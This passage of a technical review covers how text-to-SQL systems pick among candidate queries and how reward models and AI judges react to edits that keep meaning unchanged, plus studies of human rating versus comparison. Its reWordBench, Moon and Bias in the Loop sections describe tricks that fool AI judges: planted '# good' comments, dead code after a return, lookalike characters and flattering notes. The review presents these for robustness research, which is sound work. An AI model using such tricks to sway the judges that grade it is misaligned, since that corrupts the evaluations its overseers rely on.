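Grouping made the scores consistent, but the wrong group still wins on every measure in both cases. R³-SQL put the correct group first both times, and on these candidates only the pairwise votes between groups could have produced that result.

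The gas station case is weaker evidence than the chlorine case. Amount times price seems at least as natural a reading of "revenue" as amount alone, and Han and colleagues say only that the reference is correct under the dataset's semantics. Pourreza and colleagues report a similar case from the same table. The question asks for the average total price, the reference query averages the price column, and a candidate that averages amount times price counts as wrong. A judge that gets such questions right may have learned BIRD's conventions rather than a better way to interpret questions.

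### How much accuracy each part adds

Han and colleagues also tested on Spider and Spider-DK (many subjects), EHRSQL (health records), and ScienceBenchmark. The average in the table below is over all five benchmarks.

| Selection method | BIRD, development set (%) | Five-benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 71.58 | 66.58 |
| Highest mean pointwise score | 71.90 | 66.85 |
| Pointwise, no grouping | 73.14 | 67.91 |
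| Pairwise, as in CHASE-SQL | 73.34 | 68.70 |
| Grouping without the pairwise ranker | 73.47 | not reported |
| R³-SQL without new candidates | 74.25 | not reported |
| R³-SQL, full system | 75.03 | 70.65 |

On BIRD, the full system answers 29 more questions correctly than the pointwise method. Without the new candidates, the lead is 17 questions, which is the fairer measure of selection. The pairwise baseline answers only three more questions correctly than the pointwise method.

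That last difference is too small to mean much. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and the order of the baselines changed from run to run. But R³-SQL's worst run (73.99%) was better than the best run of any baseline (73.27%). With candidates from a weaker generator, the pointwise method was clearly better than the pairwise one (70.80% against 68.38%), and R³-SQL reached 71.83%.

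The reference queries also contain many errors. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports errors in 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller evaluation set from the same benchmark. Correcting the references could easily eliminate a gap of a few questions.

Han and colleagues give two different labels for the 73.47% figure. When they report score variance, they label it as R³-SQL without the pairwise ranker. In their list of ablations (versions with a part removed), they label it as the version without group scoring, and the version without the pairwise ranker gets 73.14%, the same as the plain pointwise method. The effect of grouping is small under either label. If the first is right, adding grouping to pointwise scoring produces five more correct answers. Those five probably come from the weight on group size, because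 grouping by the highest score alone changes nothing. If the second is right, removing group scoring from a version that scores 73.92% produces seven fewer correct answers.

Han and colleagues describe the pairwise baseline as a method without grouping, which is only partly true. Comparing 32 queries in both orders would take 992 calls to the ranker, but the baseline made 138 per question. The difference arises because CHASE-SQL skips the judge when two queries return the same result and gives each of them a point instead. Suppose that there are $a$ correct queries with one result and $b$ wrong ones with another, and that a correct query beats a wrong one in a fraction $p$ of comparisons. The average totals are then

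$$\text{correct: } (a-1) + 2bp \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } (b-1) + 2a(1-p)$$

The correct total is larger exactly when $p$ is above one half, whatever the group sizes. So on average CHASE-SQL already follows the majority of votes between two groups, as R³-SQL does in its final. But in CHASE-SQL, queries in the same group can still have different totals. The system returns the query with the highest total, so a large wrong group has more chances for one of its queries to get a high total by luck.

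The pointwise ranker does not always help. On EHRSQL and ScienceBenchmark, R³-SQL averaged 56.56% with it and 57.13% when the system treated all pointwise scores as equal. On the other three benchmarks, the pointwise ranker raised the average from 79.24% to 80.05%. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the pointwise ranker's specialised training used only BIRD, while the pairwise ranker started from a model trained on a much wider range of databases. The loss on the two out-of-domain benchmarks is a handful of questions each.

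R³-SQL also takes six times as long as pointwise scoring alone. On a machine with eight H200 processors, pointwise scoring made 32 calls per question and took 0.26 seconds, while R³-SQL made 32 pointwise and 107 pairwise calls and took 1.56 seconds. The pairwise baseline took 1.68 seconds.

### Two rankers that differ in more than format

The pointwise ranker very likely receives the queries' results as input, as the pairwise ranker does. The prompt in Contextual AI's *Contextual-SQL Reward Model*, the model card for the Contextual-SQL scorer, contains the schema, the question, any background hints, the query, the number of rows and the execution result. Han and colleagues started from this scorer and trained it further with the same recipe. If they kept the prompt, their ranker scored the two wrong chlorine queries 1.16 apart even though both inputs contained the same result, 201, so showing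 a judge the result is not enough to make equivalent queries score equally.

A pointwise ranker, however, scores each query without access to the other query's result. A count of 201 molecules is plausible on its own, but if a query that differs mainly in the word DISTINCT returns 71, the higher count suggests that something has been counted more than once. The lack of this comparison may well explain the chlorine case, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

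The rankers also differ in reasoning and training, apart from whether they compare queries. The pairwise ranker can write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the pointwise ranker's model card describes a direct score. The pairwise ranker was also trained by reinforcement learning, with extra reward for keeping a correct verdict when the two queries swap places, starting from a model already trained on BIRD, Spider and a synthetic collection of 2.5 million examples. Model size is a disadvantage for the pairwise ranker, which is less than a quarter as large.

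Training makes a large difference even when the format stays the same. Given one correct and one incorrect query, the pairwise ranker picked the correct one 78.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the same base model with ordinary supervised training. Pourreza and colleagues found a similar gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct query in 64.0% of pairs without special training, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash picked it in 71.0% with special training.

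Jeong and colleagues compared a pairwise judge that had no special training with the trained pointwise scorer from Contextual-SQL. Both chose from the same 32 candidates per question, and the pairwise judge compared only queries with different results. The pairwise judge scored lower with both generators, at 71.06% against 71.71% with the first and 68.12% against 70.47% with the second. With the second generator, it also scored lower than choosing from the largest group of queries with the same result, which scored 69.95%. This test has the opposite bias to the R³-SQL experiment, because only the pointwise model was trained for the task. Together, the experiments suggest that the better-trained judge tends to score higher in either format.

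Jeong and colleagues' own method shows an untrained judge up to eight candidates at once, along with notes on how similar questions in the training data map to SQL. It reached 72.75% and 72.10%, beating the pointwise scorer both times, and used far fewer calls than the pairwise judge. The notes may account for much of this result. In CHASE-SQL, a judge that ranked all the candidates in a single prompt scored 65.51%, below both the pairwise judge (73.01%) and picking from the largest group (68.84%).

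*Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more even comparison. Without extra training, four language models each used three methods to choose among five candidate queries that the model itself had written, on the BIRD development set.

| Model | First candidate | Largest group | Joint scoring | Pairwise tournament | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
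| GPT-4o-mini | 49.67 | 51.11 | 50.52 | 51.17 | 56.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.45 | 57.30 | 59.00 | 58.54 | 60.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.04 | 60.89 | 61.60 | 61.93 | 64.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.41 | 62.71 | 63.82 | 63.89 | 66.82 |

All three methods were significantly better than returning the first candidate, but for each model they scored within 1.7 points of one another. Lin and colleagues did not test the methods against each other and declined to rank them. With GPT-5.4, generating the candidates and selecting one cost $75 with the tournament, $53 with joint scoring and $36 with a simple vote. None of the methods scores queries separately, so the experiment is more informative about whether a tournament is worth its price than about pointwise judging.

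The wording of a pairwise prompt can also introduce errors. R³-SQL's prompt includes the statement that one of the two queries is correct, which is false when both come from wrong groups. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a judge that avoids this by reading both queries and their results, then labeling each query correct or incorrect. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward only if both labels are right. The judge can therefore accept or reject both queries while still comparing their results.

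### Choosing the largest group

Grouping also makes it possible to choose without a judge, by taking the result that the most candidates agree on. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, study a version for programs that they call functional majority voting. They run every program on $K$ test inputs, discard those that fail to run properly, and give program $i$ the score

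$$S(i) = \sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(o_{ik} = o_{jk})$$

where $o_{ik}$ is its output on input $k$. The score counts how often the other programs produce the same output. Programs that disagree on one unusual input still support each other on the rest, so a single edge case doesn't split the vote. A SQL query usually runs on one database and returns one result. With $K = 1$ the score is the size of the query's group minus one, and the method simply picks the largest group.

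The method needs inputs but no correct outputs. With 64 programs per problem from a small Qwen3 model, it raised accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 30.8% (the average for a single program) to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems. Across the models tested, the method matched or beat GenCluster, which forms similar groups and then has an AI judge compare them in a tournament.

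Voting depends on wrong answers being more scattered than correct ones, but often they aren't, because all the candidates come from the same model or a few similar prompts. A model that counts some molecules more than once in one query will probably make the same mistake in many of its 32 attempts. Launer and colleagues likewise found substantial agreement among incorrect programs. In the CHASE-SQL experiments, the pool contained a correct query for 82.79% of questions, but the largest group was correct for only 68.84%. Voting therefore missed an available correct answer for about one question in seven.

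Voting is still a respectable baseline for text-to-SQL. In Han and colleagues' tests, it beat both the pointwise and the pairwise method on Spider and Spider-DK by 0.3 to 1.5 points. It was worst on ScienceBenchmark, scoring 56.68% against the pointwise method's 63.13%. R³-SQL uses group size only to break ties, so a small group can still win if it does better in the pairwise comparisons.

### Queries that match by coincidence

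Grouping queries by result can put a wrong query in the correct group, because it can return the right result by luck. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) gives an example in which a generated query left out a necessary DISTINCT but still returned the right result because the database contained no duplicates. All three chlorine queries would also form one group if every molecule they count had exactly one chlorine atom.

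The cross-group votes cannot separate a lucky query from a sound one that returns the same result, because the ranker never compares members of the same group. R³-SQL relies on the pointwise ranker to score the lucky query lower. Han and colleagues report no test of this, and in both cases they print, the same ranker scored a wrong query above a correct one. Execution accuracy can't show whether the ranker scores the lucky query lower, because it counts that query as correct.

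The opposite error occurs when acceptable queries return different results and end up in separate groups. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) describes questions that ask for a single top item, such as the youngest student, when several are tied. One query returns all of them, while another ends in LIMIT 1 and returns only one. *Taming SQL Complexity* adds differences in column order and number formatting that don't matter to the user. Each split divides the votes for the correct answer, and in R³-SQL it also makes the ranker choose between two acceptable queries. Empty results cause another problem because queries can return nothing for unrelated reasons. Every candidate returned an empty result for 22 of the 1,534 BIRD questions.

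Queries that return the same result by chance on one database can return different results on another. *DPC* (2026) uses language models to construct a small database on which rival queries return different results. Another model then writes Python to answer the question on that database, and the system selects the SQL query whose result agrees with the Python answer. If the Python solution is wrong, the system can select the wrong query.

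## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

The two wrong chlorine queries differ in several ways, so their scores show that wording matters but not which part of it. An experimenter can find out by taking one output, changing a feature that doesn't affect what it does, and scoring it again. The original and the rewrite belong to the same equivalence group, so any change in score comes from the surface term. It also can't come from some hidden difference between the outputs. Programs with long variable names might be better on average because careful programmers write them, but lengthening the names with a script doesn't make a program better.

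The design has two weaknesses. A rewrite can accidentally change the meaning, which is unlikely when a script renames variables but quite possible when a language model paraphrases a paragraph. A rewrite can also change something that deserves a different score, such as readability. Minified code, for example, runs as before but is harder to read because it has short names and no spare whitespace.

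One way around the second problem is to ask only about correctness. Another, used in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), is to make the same edit to a better and a worse answer and check whether the better one still ranks higher. An edit that lowers both scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged, which is fair to the judge but can hide a problem. A model that subtracted two points from all minified code would pass, although it could still rank a tidy wrong program above a minified correct one. Wu and colleagues found that some edits barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a great deal, and they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the harm.

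### Rewriting both answers

reWordBench starts from the preference pairs in RewardBench and applies 28 transformations, each to the items it suits. Some put the text into a template, for example by adding quotation marks. Others imitate typos, speech-recognition errors or paraphrase, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and three AI judges that read both answers and choose A or B. All were near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

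The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of model on the Python and mathematics items, where guessing would score 50%.

| Edit | Scalar, before (%) | Scalar, after (%) | Pairwise, before (%) | Pairwise, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minify both programs | 88 | 83 | 98 | 93 |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 88 | 86 | 98 | 95 |
| Add "# bad" to the correct program, "# good" to the wrong one | 88 | 27 | 98 | 42 |
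| Append the other program after the final return statement | 88 | 33 | 98 | 64 |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 88 | 78 | 92 | 81 |

The opposed comments and the appended code are designed to mislead the models. They change the two programs in different ways, so their effects don't cancel. With these changes, most of the models chose the wrong program more often than the right one. The appended code comes after the return statement, so it never runs.

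Averaging accuracy across models understates the effect of the milder edits. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, one scalar model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% and another's rose from 70% to 91%. The comments don't change what the programs do, so neither shift has a functional justification, but the average counts the rise as an improvement that offsets the fall.

The mathematics edit removes a formatting cue in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered the accuracy of one Skywork reward model from above 95% to 73%. Across the models, scores tended to fall for correct solutions and rise for incorrect ones, which suggests that the models had learned to treat the box as a sign of correctness. The swap did not hurt a 20-billion-parameter InternLM model,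 whose accuracy was 94% before and 95% after.

The pairwise judges did better than the scalar models after every edit, but they also scored higher before the edits, and two of the three were much larger than any of the scalar models. A closer comparison is between Skywork's scalar model and its pairwise judge, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With opposed comments they did equally badly, at 22% and 21%. With appended code, the pairwise judge scored 62% and the scalar model only 15%. After that edit both texts contain the same two programs in opposite orders, which is easier to notice side by side. Minification hurt the pairwise judge more, lowering it from 97% to 88%, while the scalar model went from 93% to 91%. The two models also had different training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even the 70-billion-parameter Skywork judge, which sees both answers, fell from 92%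 to 59% when lookalike characters from other alphabets replaced ordinary letters, a change that a human reader can't see.

### Judging one program at a time

Moon and colleagues used a pointwise format in which the judge read a task and one program, reasoned in writing, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The programs were human solutions to beginner contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each language had 200 problems, and each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. The experimenters removed the original comments, then made one of six edits.

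The effects on GPT-4o's verdicts on Java programs were as follows. The right-hand column is 100% minus the judge's accuracy on incorrect programs.

| Edit | Correct programs accepted (%) | Incorrect programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 36.7 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 91.8 | 49.0 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 87.0 | 41.0 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.8 | 44.2 |
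| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 80.1 | 32.7 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | 59.8 | 21.5 |
| A function that nothing calls | 81.5 | 41.2 |

The gap between the columns measures how well the judge separates correct programs from incorrect ones. It is 49.8 points without edits, and every edit narrows it, at worst to 38.3 points. One point is only two programs, so the expert comment has a negligible effect on correct programs. But with the misdescribing comments, GPT-4o falls 26.7 points on correct Java programs, its largest drop, and Llama 3.1 70B falls 31.3 points on correct Go programs.

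A comment that describes a different task may be evidence that the programmer misunderstood the question, but the judge can check by reading the program. In one case that Moon and colleagues print, the judge instead repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to reject a correct program.

The "correct code" comment mostly made judges more lenient. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate rose by 35 percentage points for correct Java programs and 31 points for incorrect ones. This made it more accurate on correct programs, but hardly better at distinguishing them from incorrect ones.

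Follow-up tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python varied the size of the edit. Random one-letter variable names made the judge harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as the names got longer. Adding one unused function did not shift judgments in a consistent direction across judges and languages. Adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3% and of incorrect ones from 36.5% to 53.4%. The eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the effect may come from length rather than apparent sophistication.

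Asking the judge to write test cases first helped a little. The average size of the change caused by an edit fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. But accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge only reasoned about what the tests would show and did not run them.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Size alone didn't help, though, since comments that misdescribed the code affected GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B more than the smaller models in the same families.

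### Notes beside unchanged code

A more recent audit, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), kept the code fixed and changed the information about it in the prompt. It used 5,352 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to tasks in code generation, code repair and unit-test generation. The format is pairwise, because the judge read both answers and had to choose one, although the abstract calls it pointwise. Most conditions added a note to the prompt that contrasted the answers, for instance by calling the first "a refined revision" and the second an unrefined draft. This tests sensitivity to labels more than to the wording of code.

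The choices of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, depended almost entirely on the notes. The table shows how often it chose the first answer in code generation.

| Note about the first answer | Chosen when correct (%) | Chosen when incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| A refined revision | 86.9 | 83.2 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4 | 27.9 |

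If Zhao and colleagues had tested only pairs with the correct answer first, the note about tone would have seemed to raise accuracy to 92.6%. Swapping the answers shows that the judge was following the note. However, this judge could barely tell the programs apart without a note, so it had little other basis for choosing.

Qwen3-4B was better at the task and less affected by the note about tone. Without a note, it chose the first answer 67.5% of the time when that answer was correct and 24.6% of the time when it was not. The note about tone raised these rates to 76.4% and 33.2%. The model gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so its results may not represent the full set.

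Zhao and colleagues tested the third judge, a GPT model, only with the correct answer first. In unit-test generation, adding a note that the first answer had rich formatting and trivia lowered the judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. Even crediting that answer to a well-known model lowered accuracy to 62.5%. In code repair, describing the first answer as refined raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%. Based on the Qwen results, the same description would probably lower accuracy if the incorrect answer came first.

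Comparing the sizes of these effects with those in Moon and colleagues' experiments can't show which format resists distractors better, because the judges, programs and edits all differ. To isolate the effect of the format, an experiment must show the same judge the same distractor feature in both formats.

### Several equally good answers

A good scorer should also avoid strong preferences between different answers of equal value. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Ties, a subset of 102 hand-made prompts. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless incorrect ones. The subset measures whether a model gives similar scores to equally valid answers. It doesn't directly measure functional inconsistency, because "red" and "green" are different final answers and so aren't functionally equivalent.

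The score combines two conditions. First, every correct answer must score above every incorrect one. Second, the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of incorrect ones, and the margin is the gap between the worst correct and the best incorrect score, the second condition is

$$\min_{c \in C} r(c) - \max_{w \in W} r(w) \;>\; \max_{c \in C} r(c) - \min_{c \in C} r(c)$$

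Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2. The order is right, but the spread among the correct answers is 2, while the margin between "green" and the incorrect "brown" is only 1. In reinforcement learning, a language model would gain more by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues want the reward for becoming correct to exceed the reward for giving less varied correct answers. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't affect whether either condition holds, so the test can compare models whose scores have different scales.

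The same inequality would also work for equivalence groups in text-to-SQL, with all correct queries in $C$ and all wrong ones in $W$. The chlorine scores fail the first condition.

Among the leading models in the 2025 results, LMUnit, an AI judge with 70 billion parameters, had the highest Ties score, at 90.6. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had the best average over the whole benchmark but scored 81.2 on Ties, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. Prompted judges may benefit from their coarse scales. When they rate answers separately from 1 to 10, they often give several answers the same number, and if every correct answer gets a 9, the scores for correct answers have no spread.

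Malik and colleagues also trained their own scalar models with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their best models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with one set of preference data, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with the two combined. All three are pointwise in use and were trained with the same kind of loss, so a pointwise model can come close to meeting both conditions, and its score depends heavily on the training data.

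### Training models to ignore wording

If training data can make scores more even, developers can try adding examples for that purpose. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response $y$ in a set of human-rated conversations. They then trained a pointwise reward model to predict the rating $s$ and to score the paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ like the original:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

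If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, the second part is the squared difference between the two surface terms. Ordinary preference training does not constrain this difference. The weight $\alpha$ was 10 in the main experiments. The first part is still necessary because a model could make the second part zero by giving every response the same score.

The table compares this model with one that had standard training. Original accuracy is on RewardBench and transformed accuracy on reWordBench.

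| Category | Original, standard (%) | Original, regularised (%) | Transformed, standard (%) | Transformed, regularised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on the transformed test by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered accuracy on the original test by 2 to 6 points in all four. Wu and colleagues argue that original accuracy partly reflects overfitting. The boxed answers support this, since a model that stops relying on the box should lose points on the original test. But overfitting doesn't explain the safety results, where the regularised model was less accurate on both tests and had a smaller drop between them only because its original accuracy was lower.

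Adding the paraphrases as training examples with the same ratings helped less than the penalty in every category. The penalty also helped with transformations other than paraphrase. In hard chat, the drop under paraphrase hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average drop under the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The reasoning category improved even though the training conversations contained no dedicated code or arithmetic.

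The regularised model was also useful for choosing responses, whether picking the best of 64 or selecting responses for further training. Its outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. Their method, Crome, instead creates ties by taking two answers to the same question and pairing both with an unrelated question. Neither answer is good for the new question, so "tie" is the right label however differently they are written, and training uses the tie loss described earlier. Crome also uses a language model to identify the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite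 answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. These rewrites become ordinary preference pairs, much like the altered optimisation programs of Zhou and colleagues.

Because reWordBench had not been released, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 transformations, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones above. In one experiment, a pairwise preference model with standard training scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the rebuilt test. With Crome training, it scored 85.2% and 67.9%. Of the 7.9-point gain on transformed inputs, 4.5 points came from higher accuracy on the original inputs and 3.4 from a smaller drop under transformation. The Crome model still lost 17 points on the transformed inputs, although it compares answers directly.

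Crome also improved pointwise models. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, a Bradley-Terry model's average on RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome improved robustness without reducing original accuracy. But it also added new preference pairs about real differences in quality, which probably account for much of the improvement.

A model can fit the ties on unrelated questions by giving similar scores to all off-topic answers, while still preferring one style among on-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and labelling that pair a tie. Models trained this way did best on the rebuilt reWordBench, while those trained with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. This result is consistent with the concern about style preferences, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

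For programs and queries, developers can create ties without a paraphraser by running the candidates and pairing those that give the same result, provided the check is strict enough to exclude coincidental matches. Both methods were instead trained on general conversation data, so their results don't show how much such pairs would reduce functional inconsistency in a text-to-SQL scorer.

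## Human raters: giving scores versus making comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, partly because of a belief that people compare outputs more reliably than they score them. Experiments support this belief for many kinds of judgment, but they provide much less evidence about functionally equivalent outputs, which few of them included.

### Why developers chose comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparison labels could train deep reinforcement learning systems. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked the better clip, called the two equal or said that they couldn't compare them. A reward model fitted to these labels then trained the agent. The researchers used comparisons mainly because they had found that people could give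 consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They report this from experience and give no measurements.

The same paper also compares the two kinds of label using a program instead of people. The program knew each clip's true reward and supplied either the winner of a pair or the clip's total reward. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that predicting them directly was difficult. On the Atari games, the experimenters clipped the rewards, which avoided that difficulty, and neither kind of label was consistently better. These results come from fitting a model to perfect labels, so they can't show which format people handle better.

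Later researchers often adopted the rationale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes comparisons as popular because researchers assume that people find comparing easier than scoring.

### Measuring the noise in each format

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 workers in each experiment. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for each item or to see items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. To make the two formats comparable, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

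| Task | Error when comparing (%) | Error when scoring (%) | Time when comparing (s) | Time when scoring (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 84 | 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 66 | 134 |
| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 105 | 185 |
| Product taglines | 29 | 31 | 251 | 342 |
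| Counting spelling mistakes | 40 | 46 | 144 | 525 |

Workers were faster and more accurate at comparing than at scoring in every task, though the gap in error ranges from 2 to 29 points. The relevance and tagline tasks have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Those two tasks are the most similar to judging a chatbot's replies, and their gaps are among the smallest.

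Scores can be turned into comparisons, but not the reverse. Even so, comparisons derived from scores may be less accurate than direct ones, because people who compare two items seem to make a different judgment, with different errors, than they would by scoring each item and subtracting.

A comparison still carries less information than a number, so lower noise per answer doesn't settle which format gives better estimates. Shah and colleagues analyse this with a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but has normally distributed noise. A score is an item's true quality plus noise with variance $\sigma_s^2$. A comparison reveals only which of two items comes out ahead after noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$ enters the difference. With $d$ items and a large number $n$ of judgments spread evenly, the worst-case squared error per item, for the best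 possible estimator, is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\sigma_s^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_c)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_c))$, where $B$ bounds how far any quality can be from zero and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As judgments accumulate, both errors shrink at the same rate, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is more accurate. That depends on the noise, and comparison is more accurate when its noise is low enough.

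The theorem's bounds are too loose to show how low the noise must be in practice. Since $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, the upper bound guarantees that comparisons do better only if their noise variance is less than 1/80 of the scores'. The lower bound guarantees that scores do better only if their noise variance is less than 1/5,000 of the comparisons'. Most real tasks probably fall between these thresholds. Shah and colleagues recommend first trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

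They also estimated the true values for three of the tasks, using answers from five workers per format. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508). Scores did slightly better on spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Comparisons ranked the items better on all three tasks, which is more relevant to best-of-N selection than squared error. Even on spelling, their rank correlation with the truth was 0.277, against 0.129 for scores.

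### How ties affect agreement

Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from how researchers treat ties. In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues had six Microsoft employees judge web pages for 51 search queries. They either rated a page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or chose the better of two pages, with no option to call them equal. When one employee preferred a page, another agreed about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% for preferences inferred from the ratings.

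The inferred figure depends on how ties are treated. When two pages had the same rating, the researchers chose a winner at random, so two assessors would agree on such a pair half the time. The gap narrowed when they assumed a higher rate of agreement on ties. Direct comparison still had significantly higher agreement when the assumed rate was up to about 70%, but ratings had significantly higher agreement when it was above 80%. A five-point scale produces many ties, which are correct if the pages are equally good and otherwise reflect a failure to distinguish them.

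Comparing was also faster, at a median of 2.9 seconds per judgment against 6.3 for rating. This was partly because the preferred page stayed on screen for the next comparison, but comparisons that included a new page still took only 3.9 seconds. Comparing a whole set of pages can take longer than rating it, however, because it can require more judgments. Fifteen pages need 15 ratings, or about 95 seconds at the median rate, while all 105 comparisons would take about five minutes. The assessors' preferences were transitive in over 99% of triples, so a sorting procedure can skip most pairs. With a further shortcut for bad pages, about 40 comparisons were enough, which would take just under two minutes.

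Asking how strongly someone prefers an answer is a compromise between scoring and comparing. Carterette and colleagues tried a "definitely better" button, but assessors used it inconsistently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) had more success asking labellers for their willingness to pay. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison, and training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% smaller than Bradley-Terry training on the winners alone. Preference strength could matter a good deal for equivalent outputs, because an amount near zero shows that two outputs are worth almost the same, which the winner alone doesn't show. But Lambert notes that when labellers mark a preference as strong or slight, developers often keep only the winner for training.

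### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked whether the two formats lead to the same preferences. For 500 pairs of chatbot responses, one group of annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and another compared the two responses directly, with ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

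| Verdict from ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Human raters' scores and comparisons disagree for 59.4% of pairs. The two formats pick different winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In the rest of the disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other doesn't. The paper's introduction swaps the 59.4% figure with the 58% for its AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

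Different people also used the two formats, 13 in each, so some of the disagreement is between people. Within the comparison format, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two labels was a tie. Under the same rule, the table gives about the same agreement between ratings and comparisons, 63.1%. Labels pooled from three people should agree somewhat better than that, so the format may have a real effect, but the headline figure of 60% greatly overstates it.

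Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators for their reasons, which suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating than when comparing. It's unclear which format leads people to favour density. According to the abstract, annotators rated dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In the example the paper discusses, however, annotators who compared responses preferred one for its density, while those who rated it penalised it for being dense.

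The feedback format also affected the reward models trained on it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Both models scored each response separately. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points over a random choice, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. Training on comparisons can therefore look better when people evaluate responses by comparing them than when they rate them.

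### What people notice when they see two options

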